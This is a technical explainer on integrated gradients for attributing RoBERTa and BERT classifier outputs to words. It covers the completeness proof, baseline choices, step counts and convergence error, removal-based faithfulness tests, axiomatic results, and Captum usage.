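# Integrated gradients for word-level attribution in transformer text classifiers: completeness, baselines and step counts

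## How integrated gradients assigns a score to each word

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It gives each part of the input a signed score, called an attribution. The score measures how far that part moved the output from its value for a neutral reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. In a text classifier, the parts are words. For a film review that the classifier labels positive, IG might give "delightful" a large positive score, "overlong" a smaller negative one and "the" a score near zero.

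IG's scores sum to the model's output for the text minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and many other ways of highlighting words lack it. It holds exactly in theory, but in practice a computer has to estimate an integral from a limited number of samples, so the sum is generally approximate. The user has to choose the baseline and the number of samples (the step count). Both choices change the scores, sometimes by enough to change which word looks most important.

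### From a sentence to a class score

The classifiers discussed here are BERT or RoBERTa models trained further on labelled examples. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are language models that were first trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. A convenient example is the sentence "This is illuminating!", which Potts feeds to a RoBERTa sentiment model in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

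A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its smallest units are bytes, so it can represent any text, and the tokenizer splits a rare or misspelt word into several tokens. The sample sentence becomes four tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and another at the end, which makes six.

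Each token's id is a row number in a table. The row holds the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the base-size model, so the sentence enters the network as 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. The RoBERTa code in Hugging Face's widely used model library then adds a vector for the token's position and another for its text segment, and applies LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each token vector to a fixed mean and spread. The vectors then pass through twelve transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from the other tokens into every token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately.

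The last part of the classifier keeps only the vector at the start marker and drops the other five. It passes that vector through a dense layer, a tanh function and a final linear layer, which gives one raw score, or logit, per class. A softmax can turn the logits into probabilities. The word "illuminating" affects the positive logit only through attention, and over twelve layers its effect is mixed with those of every other token, so no single weight in the model gives the word's contribution.

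Write $F$ for the whole computation from the 4,608 numbers to one output, say the positive logit. (Dropout, the random deletion of values during training, has to be off, or $F$ would give different outputs for the same input.)

### Why the method needs a path

The natural way to find out how an input affects a function is to change it slightly and observe the output. This works for embeddings, which consist of real numbers, but not for token ids, because id 5,001 is not a slightly larger version of id 5,000 and no id lies between them. The Hugging Face code accepts embedding vectors in place of ids. The gradient of $F$ gives the slope of the output at the actual input with respect to each of the 4,608 numbers in the embeddings. Multiplying each slope by its number gives gradient times input, an attribution method that takes little compute and uses no path or integral.

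It breaks where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives 0 × 2 = 0. Yet the output is 1 higher at $x = 2$ than at $x = 0$, and only $x$ changed.

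Real classifiers have the same problem, usually called saturation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a comparison of attribution methods on text classifiers, explains that the gradients of a well-fitted function may be close to zero. The problem is worst when $F$ is a probability. If a classifier assigns 99.9% to "positive", that probability can barely rise, so the gradient is tiny for every word, however much the word contributed to the prediction. Using the logit as $F$ removes the flattening caused by converting logits to probabilities, but not any flattening in earlier layers.

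IG avoids the flat-spot problem by averaging the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output.

IG needs a baseline because its path has to start somewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A black image can reasonably represent absence for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. People have used a vector of zeros, the mask token (which hides words during pre-training) and the padding token (which fills up short texts), among others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token because its model's training repeatedly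 replaced tokens with masks, and notes more generally that the baseline determines what an attribution measures. RoBERTa's pre-training also used the mask token, though its later training on labelled texts normally doesn't.

### The formula and the proof of completeness

Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline and $i$ one of their dimensions (one of the 4,608 in the sample sentence). The attribution of dimension $i$ is

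$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ marks the position on a straight line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of the output in direction $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in dimension $i$ from the baseline to the input. All dimensions change together, so at any $\alpha$ every word has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline to its input value.

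Completeness follows from two facts of first-year calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at position $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of all the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the left-hand side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, so

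$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, so it also covers networks with kinked activations such as ReLU. RoBERTa is differentiable everywhere because its feed-forward layers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and the other operations that compute the logit are also smooth.

The proof holds for any smooth path between the same two points, and for any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues have separate arguments for preferring the straight line. Even a baseline of random noise would give complete attributions, but they would account for the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on noise, which is probably not the comparison a user wants.

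### A toy model of "not bad"

A model small enough to work by hand makes the point concrete. Give each word of "not bad" a single number, $n$ for "not" and $b$ for "bad", with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the sentiment score be

$$F(n, b) = -b + 2nb .$$

The output is 0 with neither word, −1 with "bad" alone, 0 with "not" alone, and +1 with both. The slope is $2b$ in the direction of "not" and $-1 + 2n$ in the direction of "bad".

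The baseline is (0, 0), where both words are absent. On the straight line from there to (1, 1), both numbers equal $\alpha$. The slope for "not" is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the slope for "bad" is $-1 + 2\alpha$, which averages 0. So "not" scores 1 and "bad" scores 0, and the total is 1, as completeness requires.

With (0, 1) as the baseline, "bad" is already present and only "not" is missing. The slope for "not" is 2 along the whole path, so "not" scores 2. The value for "bad" stays at 1, so "bad" scores 0 whatever its slope. The total is 2, which again matches the change in output, from −1 to +1. With the opposite baseline, (1, 0), "not" is already present and the path adds "bad".

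| Baseline $(n, b)$ | Words already present | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | "bad" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | "not" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, but their scores differ because each baseline sets a different comparison. With baseline (0, 0), the scores show how much each word contributes to the difference in output between "not bad" and an empty text. With (0, 1), they show the effect of adding "not" to a text that already contains "bad". The rows for (0, 0) and (1, 0) have the same total, but the first assigns all of it to "not" and the second assigns all of it to "bad", so checking the total cannot distinguish them.

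The zero for "bad" in the first row is also somewhat misleading, because the model does use the word. Early on the path, when "not" is still weak, increasing "bad" lowers the output. Later, when "not" is nearly at full strength, increasing "bad" raises the output, and the two effects cancel. IG gives each input a single score, so it cannot separately show interactions between words, such as negation.

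### From vector dimensions to words

In the toy model each word has one number. In RoBERTa each token has 768, and IG gives every one of them its own attribution. Nobody wants to look at these separately, so the standard practice is to add them up. For a token $t$,

$$s_t = \sum_{d=1}^{768} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x).$$

A token's score is the dot product of two vectors: the difference between the token's embedding and its baseline embedding, and the average gradient along the path. Both *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* define IG in this form. If the tokenizer has split a word, the word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For example, if "unwatchable" came out as three tokens with scores of −0.9, −0.4 and +0.1, the word would score −1.2.

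Summing preserves the total because each attribution goes into exactly one token and each token into exactly one word. This is a reason to be careful with other ways of reducing a token's 768 numbers to one. The length of the attribution vector, for instance, is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against the class, and the lengths do not generally add up to the same total.

The sum of attributions must include tokens that are not words. Start and end markers also receive attributions, and leaving them out can make the sum differ from the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, avoid this on a RoBERTa model by keeping the markers identical in the baseline and the input. The markers then score zero because the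 integral is multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, which is zero for them.

Rescaling scores for display can also change their total without anyone noticing. In the "This is illuminating!" example, Potts sums over the 768 dimensions to get six token scores, then subtracts their mean and divides by their norm. This works for colouring words on a screen, but the rescaled scores sum to zero whatever the classifier did, and a token with a small positive attribution becomes negative if it is below the mean. Only the scores from before this rescaling can be read as shares of a logit.

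### Estimating the integral

No one can solve the integral for RoBERTa with pen and paper. The usual substitute is a Riemann sum: pick $m$ evenly spaced points on the path, compute the gradient at each and take the average. Sundararajan and colleagues use the version known as a right Riemann sum, which includes the input itself and leaves out the baseline:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

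Here $m$ is the step count. Each step requires one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so using 300 steps takes about 300 times as much computation as gradient times input.

The exact integral satisfies completeness, but the sum need not. The amount by which it misses is the convergence delta,

$$\delta = \sum_i \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big),$$

in the units of the output (logits, if $F$ is a logit). A delta of 0.1 means little if the logit moved by 5 and a great deal if it moved by 0.2. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, therefore divide by the true difference and call the result the approximation error:

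$$\mathrm{AE} = \frac{|\delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}.$$

In those two cases the relative error is 2% and 50%. If a text's output is close to the output at the baseline, the denominator is nearly zero and a negligible delta can produce a relative error of several hundred percent, so it makes sense to look at both the delta and the relative error.

In the toy model, the error shrinks as the number of steps $m$ grows. From the baseline (0, 0), the average of $k/m$ over the $m$ points is $(m + 1)/2m$, slightly more than the true average of one half. "Not" therefore scores $1 + 1/m$ and "bad" scores $1/m$, for a total of $1 + 2/m$ instead of the correct 1. The error is 20% at 10 steps and 4% at 50. With a single step, the total is 3 and the two scores equal gradient times input, as they always do for a one-step right Riemann sum from a zero baseline.

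The overshoot comes from the summation rule as much as from the number of steps. Both slopes rise along the path, and a right sum samples each interval at its upper end. Sampling at the lower ends would give $1 - 2/m$, and sampling at the midpoints would give exactly 1 for any $m$, because the slopes in this model change linearly along the path. The number of steps needed also depends on the baseline. From (0, 1), the only slope that contributes is constant, so one step is enough. A step count that is enough for one baseline may therefore not be enough for another, even for the same model and text.

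Adding steps can increase the error before reducing it. For the earlier function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ between 0 and 2, five steps put two points on the sloping part, giving an estimate of 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Six steps still put only two points there, because the third lands exactly on the kink, where software commonly takes the slope to be 0. The estimate drops to 0.67, and the error rises from 20% to 33%. Makino and colleagues saw errors rise and fall similarly with language models, which have no such kinks but do have short stretches of path where the gradient changes abruptly.

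The number of steps needed also depends on the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used the convergence delta to compare nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on generative language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the delta barely changed beyond 500 steps. Qwen's delta was more erratic, so the paper used 1,000 steps for that model.

A small delta is necessary but not sufficient for good scores, because errors in different words can cancel. For example, the exact scores for $G(n, b) = n^2 + n - b^2$, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), are 2 and −1. A right Riemann sum with $m$ steps gives $2 + 1/m$ and $-1 - 1/m$. The total is 1 for every $m$, so the delta is zero even with two steps, when the scores are 2.5 and −1.5. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to compute IG exactly for piecewise-linear networks.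 On image classifiers, the sampled attributions differed from the exact ones by 25 to 45% on average. That technique does not work for a smooth model like RoBERTa, where the practical alternative is to double the step count and check whether the individual scores change.

### Testing the scores by removing words

Suppose the delta is tiny and the scores are stable. They are then a correct calculation of IG for the chosen baseline. Whether they reflect what the classifier actually used, a property known as faithfulness, is a further matter, and the most common tests of it work by cutting words out. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, set out two measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $r$ the set of top-scored words, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

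$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

If the top words carried the prediction, removing them should lower the predicted class's probability, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should change the probability little, so low sufficiency is good. IG scores every word, so someone has to choose a cut-off for the top words. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many tokens as human annotators marked on average or average the measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

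When a BERT-based classifier was tested on film reviews, a random ordering of the tokens scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency, while simple gradients scored 0.142 and 0.112. On this scale, a difference of a few hundredths between two versions of IG is modest but not trivial.

Both measures can be computed for "not bad" by using the toy output in place of a probability and setting removed words to 0. The baseline (0, 0) does better on both. With this baseline, "not" has the highest score. Removing "not" changes the output from 1 to −1, so comprehensiveness is 2, and keeping only "not" gives an output of 0, so sufficiency is 1. With the baseline (1, 0), "bad" has the highest score, which gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 2.

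Definitions vary between papers. Aghababaei and colleagues work with a model that outputs a level of agency instead of a class probability. They rank words by the absolute size of their scores and take the absolute value of both differences. Removing words therefore counts the same whether it raises or lowers the output by a given amount, whereas DeYoung and colleagues treat a rise in confidence after the removal as a bad sign. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, set the cutoff at the top 20% of words. In their appendix, they reverse the subtraction in the formula for comprehensiveness but still describe higher scores as better. This looks like a mistake, since that description fits the order given above.

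A deeper difficulty is that a review with a fifth of its words missing is a strange text, and the output may change because the classifier wasn't trained on anything like it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about images with altered pixels and gave it as a reason for relying on axioms instead of such tests. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that exploiting the difference between whole and cut-up texts can greatly inflate the results. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, the comprehensiveness of random word scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2.

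A researcher who compares two baselines on one fixed classifier is not gaming anything, which makes the comparison safer. But it is still not neutral, because removing a word means replacing it with a mask or padding, or closing the gap, and that choice is in effect another baseline. If the test substitutes padding tokens, integrated gradients with a padding baseline has an advantage, since its scores already account for that kind of change.

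## The 2017 text models and their advice on baselines and step counts

Sundararajan and colleagues tried IG on two non-transformer text models, a convolutional network that classified questions and a large translation system. People still follow the resulting advice when they set up IG for BERT or RoBERTa, so it matters whether the reasons for it also apply to transformers.

### Classifying questions and translating sentences

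The first model classified questions about tables by whether the answer should be a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other string. Hand-written rules for this task rely on trigger phrases, such as "when" at the start of a question about a date. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to find new triggers by seeing which words affected a trained classifier's predictions. They trained a convolutional network, which scans text with filters a few words wide, on the WikiTableQuestions dataset and used all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

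The attributions mostly matched the known rules, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a numeric answer too. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", they showed that the word "charles" wrongly counted towards the yes/no class, presumably because of some accident in the training questions. These results make the method look useful, but the published evidence is only nine coloured questions. The paper doesn't report whether replacing "charles" with another name changed the prediction, or whether a different baseline would have picked out the same words.

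The translation system was an LSTM, a network that reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. The output was the probability of one German token, so each token of the translation needed its own attributions. The baseline set every input embedding to zero except the start and end markers. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", IG attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". The authors again judged the results by eye.

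### A near-zero output at the baseline

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" first recommends checking that the model's output is close to zero at the baseline. The attributions then add up to roughly the output itself, so a reader can ignore the baseline. A near-zero output is easy to get from an image model with a thousand classes, which can give almost any class a probability near zero on a black image.

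A near-zero baseline score is harder to get from a sentiment classifier with two classes. The two probabilities sum to 1, so they can't both be near zero, and an undecided model gives 0.5 to each. Both logits can be zero, but that zero is arbitrary, since adding 3 to each leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the two logits is a better choice, because a difference of zero means the model is undecided.

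Aghababaei and colleagues still ask for a baseline with near-zero output in their RoBERTa study, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses the same criterion to choose between two baselines for a language model. With one token, the output was 1.36 for mask tokens and 1.40 for padding tokens, so neither was near zero. With 25 tokens, the outputs were 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, and with 100 tokens they were 0.07 and 1.12. The paper concludes that the mask is the better baseline.

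I would not put much weight on that argument.

For any baseline $x'$, subtracting the constant $F(x')$ from the model's output makes the output at $x'$ exactly zero without changing any gradient or attribution. The near-zero condition therefore affects how people may read the scores, but it gives no reason to think one baseline produces better scores than another.

### Absence of signal and the zero vector

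Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline convey a complete absence of signal as well as produce a near-zero output. Imperceptible changes to a photograph of a microscope can bring a classifier's score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions from that baseline could reflect the altered photograph as much as the input. Black images and pure noise both meet the first requirement, and the researchers prefer black partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges.

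For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the zero vector as the baseline. The paper acknowledges that this is not a valid input, since no word has that embedding, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors (small norms), whose length would be zero in the limit.

The argument is plausible for models that use word vectors directly. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) notes that the norm does encode importance in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. But it finds that BERT expresses importance through how much a token's vector mixes with its context, and suggests that this is because LayerNorm fixes the norm at every layer. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) finds that frequent words have shorter transformed vectors inside BERT's attention step (a rank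 correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length). However, the attention step produces those vectors, while IG's path runs through the embeddings.

Studies of BERT's word vectors disagree about whether frequent words have smaller norms. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that frequent words lie near the origin in English BERT but far from it in the multilingual version. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a study that found smaller norms for more frequent words. Frequency is also a poor sign that a word is unimportant in sentiment analysis, where "not" is both common and decisive.

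LayerNorm also changes the effect of a zero vector. If the path runs through RoBERTa's word embeddings, the model still adds position and segment vectors to a zero word vector, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. The first transformer layer therefore receives a full-sized vector that encodes a position but no word. This might be a reasonable stand-in for a missing word, but such vectors never occurred in training.

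The requirement that a baseline carry no signal has held up better than the use of the zero vector to meet it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used padding embeddings to make an "empty question" and left the accompanying image, table or passage unchanged. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that an untrained padding vector could happen to lie close to a meaningful word, whereas the mask has stood in for many different words during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that models trained only to predict the next token have no learned vector for missing information, so neither zeros nor padding represents it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in IG's results in one experiment and speculated that the zero baseline was the cause. Most of these arguments concern what a vector ought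 to mean, and they need testing against a model's behaviour.

### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They reported that the translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it is highly nonlinear. At 1,000 steps per output token, explaining a five-token translation takes 5,000 gradient computations.

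A transformer is also deep and highly nonlinear, so the translation model's range is probably the safer starting point for BERT or RoBERTa. Neither range guarantees a small enough convergence delta, so it is better to check the delta on the model and text at hand and raise the step count if the delta is too large.

### Why the path is straight

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line with axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have. Besides completeness, they used these:

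- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they score the same.

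Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom where the output is flat. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass a score backwards through the network, avoid this by using finite differences instead of gradients. But finite differences don't obey the chain rule, so these methods can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs.

IG belongs to a larger family called path methods. For a path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the score of feature $i$ is

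$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

They also discussed a rival method from economics, Shapley-Shubik, which switches features one at a time from baseline to input value, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over all possible orders, each of which is a different path. Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On IG's straight-line path, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so it alone determines the output and IG gives it the whole score of 1. Under Shapley-Shubik, the feature switched second gets the credit, so each averages one half. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

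| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley-Shubik) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curve $(\alpha, 3\alpha^2)$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

On the curve in the last row, $x_2$ is the smaller number until $\alpha = 1/3$, so it receives the first 1/3 of the output. After that $x_1$ is smaller and receives the other 2/3. Every row satisfies completeness, as every baseline did for "not bad". Attributions that add up exactly are therefore evidence that there were enough steps, but they can't justify a choice of path or baseline.

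They also objected that Shapley-Shubik requires a lot of computation, since $n$ features have $n!$ orders, and that it creates strange inputs by mixing parts of the input with parts of the baseline. For BERT and RoBERTa with a mask baseline, the second objection arguably applies to integrated gradients instead. Their pre-training included many texts with some words masked, but no vectors partway between a mask and a word, which make up the straight-line path of integrated gradients.

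### Corrections to the proofs

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found gaps in the proofs of completeness and uniqueness. Completeness can fail for a continuous function that has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample, climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas require that the function have bounded steepness and be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. A smooth model such as RoBERTa meets this condition on any bounded path. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ fails it when the input is (1, 1), because the whole straight-line path runs along the kink.

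The symmetry claim fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only to features with equal starting values and equal final values, and otherwise the path can curve. Suppose a feature follows $\alpha^2$ if it changes by more than 2, and $\alpha$ otherwise. Two symmetric features with the same endpoints always move together, so this rule preserves symmetry, yet it produces the curve in the table. (Lerma and Lucas give a different curve, which can double back for some inputs, including this one.) They argue only that symmetry doesn't require straight lines, and see no reason to abandon them. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) likewise includes a proof that its path, which adapts to the model's gradients, preserves symmetry.

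The axiom constrains attributions even less for text. It applies only when two embedding dimensions have identical values at both ends of the path and interchangeable roles in the network, and a trained transformer is very unlikely to contain such a pair.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim about path methods was also false. It relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to neural networks. A method that uses a path that doubles back can satisfy all four axioms and still give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output, which no average over one-directional paths can do. The result holds if another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, is added to forbid such negative scores. The remaining methods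 are all averages over one-directional paths, and they include IG and Shapley-Shubik.

The same paper shows that IG scores can be unstable for functions with kinks. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and a zero baseline, moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) transfers the entire score from $x_1$ to $x_2$. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the scores also change at a bounded rate.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave sets of axioms that do single out IG. One set adds affine scale invariance to symmetry, which means, for example, that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must leave its score unchanged. Affine scale invariance rules out the bending rule above, since measuring $x_2$ in units three times as large would straighten the path and change the scores. Among one-directional single paths,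 only the straight line satisfies both axioms.

Another characterization starts from how a method divides a product among its variables. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a zero baseline and both inputs at 2, IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, in proportion to its exponent, while the Shapley value splits the output equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division more equitable, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

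Embedding dimensions have no units, so a related argument in Apollo Research's *Interpretability* post may suit text better. It concerns hidden layers, whose coordinate axes are largely arbitrary, and requires attributions to behave sensibly when someone rotates those axes. A straight line stays straight under rotation, and a token's total IG score stays the same. The post's proof starts from the claim about path methods that Lundstrom and colleagues had to repair, so it needs their extra axiom too. Apollo Research also admits it has no principled way to pick a baseline. The uniqueness theorems don't provide one either, since they all take the baseline as given.

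### Averaging over many baselines

One response is to stop looking for a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

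Their motivating case was the black-image baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of zero even if the pixel matters. Integrating over the full path for each of many baselines would take a lot of computation, so each sample draws one training example as the baseline and one position on the path, and takes one gradient there. The scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, so they explain how the output for this input differs from the output for a typical input rather than an empty one.

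On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures. The margins were mostly small (3.731 against 3.667 on one measure), and the significance test treats the 18 measures as independent even though they are closely related. Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients mainly for use during training, where one sample per example can be enough because errors average out over many updates. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that a single sample still gave poorer attributions than a full axiomatic method, so anyone explaining one text should expect to need many samples.

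Their experiments covered images, gene expression and health records. Text is harder because a review used as the baseline differs from the input review in length and in the words at each position. The path might run from "not" to "film" because each is the third word in its review, and the baseline review also has its own sentiment.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw their baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline and the input. They prove that the average equals a single weighted integral, which costs no more than ordinary IG. With uniform sampling it is

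$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the path, so ordinary completeness no longer holds. If the gradients contain random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of its former value. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three small functions. But on a linear model the scores halve, while the noise's standard deviation falls only to 58%, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

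The weighting also downplays the part of the path near the baseline, where a saturated model's output changes most. For the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ between 0 and 2, the path-sampled version gives 0.25 instead of IG's 1. The user still has to choose the initial baseline.

### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that authors should state them. The first few items on its ten-item checklist cover the model, the output (a logit or a probability, for example), what counts as a feature, how scores were combined or rescaled for display, and the baseline. For a text classifier, this means saying whether the scores belong to tokens or words and what happened to the start and end markers.

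The items on method cover what it means for a feature to be absent, the path and step count, the axioms that hold, and the size of the approximation error. The remaining items, on evidence, are a check that the scores change when someone randomizes the model's weights, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. A worked example for an image classifier specifies a blurred baseline and 200 steps, with an error below 1% relative to a 2,000-step reference.

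By this standard, the 2017 text experiments are thinly documented. Sundararajan and colleagues name both baselines, but they give no step count for the question classifier and no measure of faithfulness for either model. Sarpong and Commey's proposed checklist does not specify which baseline to use. They treat dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers omit the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones.

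## Running integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier with Captum

Captum is Meta's open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, the framework that Hugging Face's RoBERTa code uses. Its IG functions have defaults for the baseline, the step count and the summation rule, so a user can compute word attributions without choosing any of them. The default baseline is odd for RoBERTa, and two less obvious arguments, the position ids and the attention mask, can distort the results without raising an error.

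### From token ids to scores

Captum's plain IG class interpolates the inputs themselves, which is no use when the inputs are token ids. Captum's *FAQ* suggests a second class, LayerIntegratedGradients, which runs the path through the output of a layer inside the model. The user supplies a function that returns the logits, the number of the class to explain, and a layer, such as RoBERTa's table of word embeddings. Captum then works as follows:

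1. It runs the model on the text's token ids and records the layer's output (6 × 768 numbers for "This is illuminating!").
2. It does the same with the baseline's token ids.
3. It computes baseline + α × (input − baseline) from these two outputs, for every sampled α.
4. For each α it runs the model on the original token ids again, but replaces the layer's output with the interpolated vectors.
5. It takes the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to those vectors.
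6. It multiplies each gradient by the weight of its step, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by input minus baseline.
7. On request, it runs the model normally on the text and on the baseline, and subtracts the difference between the two outputs from the sum of the attributions. This gives the convergence delta.

The result still has 768 numbers per token, and the user has to add them up.

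In step 4, everything that bypasses the chosen layer still comes from the original text, even at the start of the path, but in step 7 the model processes the baseline from scratch. If the two runs give different outputs, the delta will be wrong.

The arithmetic in steps 3 and 6 is simple enough to check by hand. Captum's short guide *Integrated Gradients* uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zeros. The output stays at 0 for the first half of the path. After that the slopes are 1 and −1, so the exact scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. Captum returns both, with a delta of about 0.00001. In the guide's last example, the slopes change abruptly a third of the way along the path, and 100 steps give 3.343 and −1.337 instead of the exact 3.333 and −1.333.

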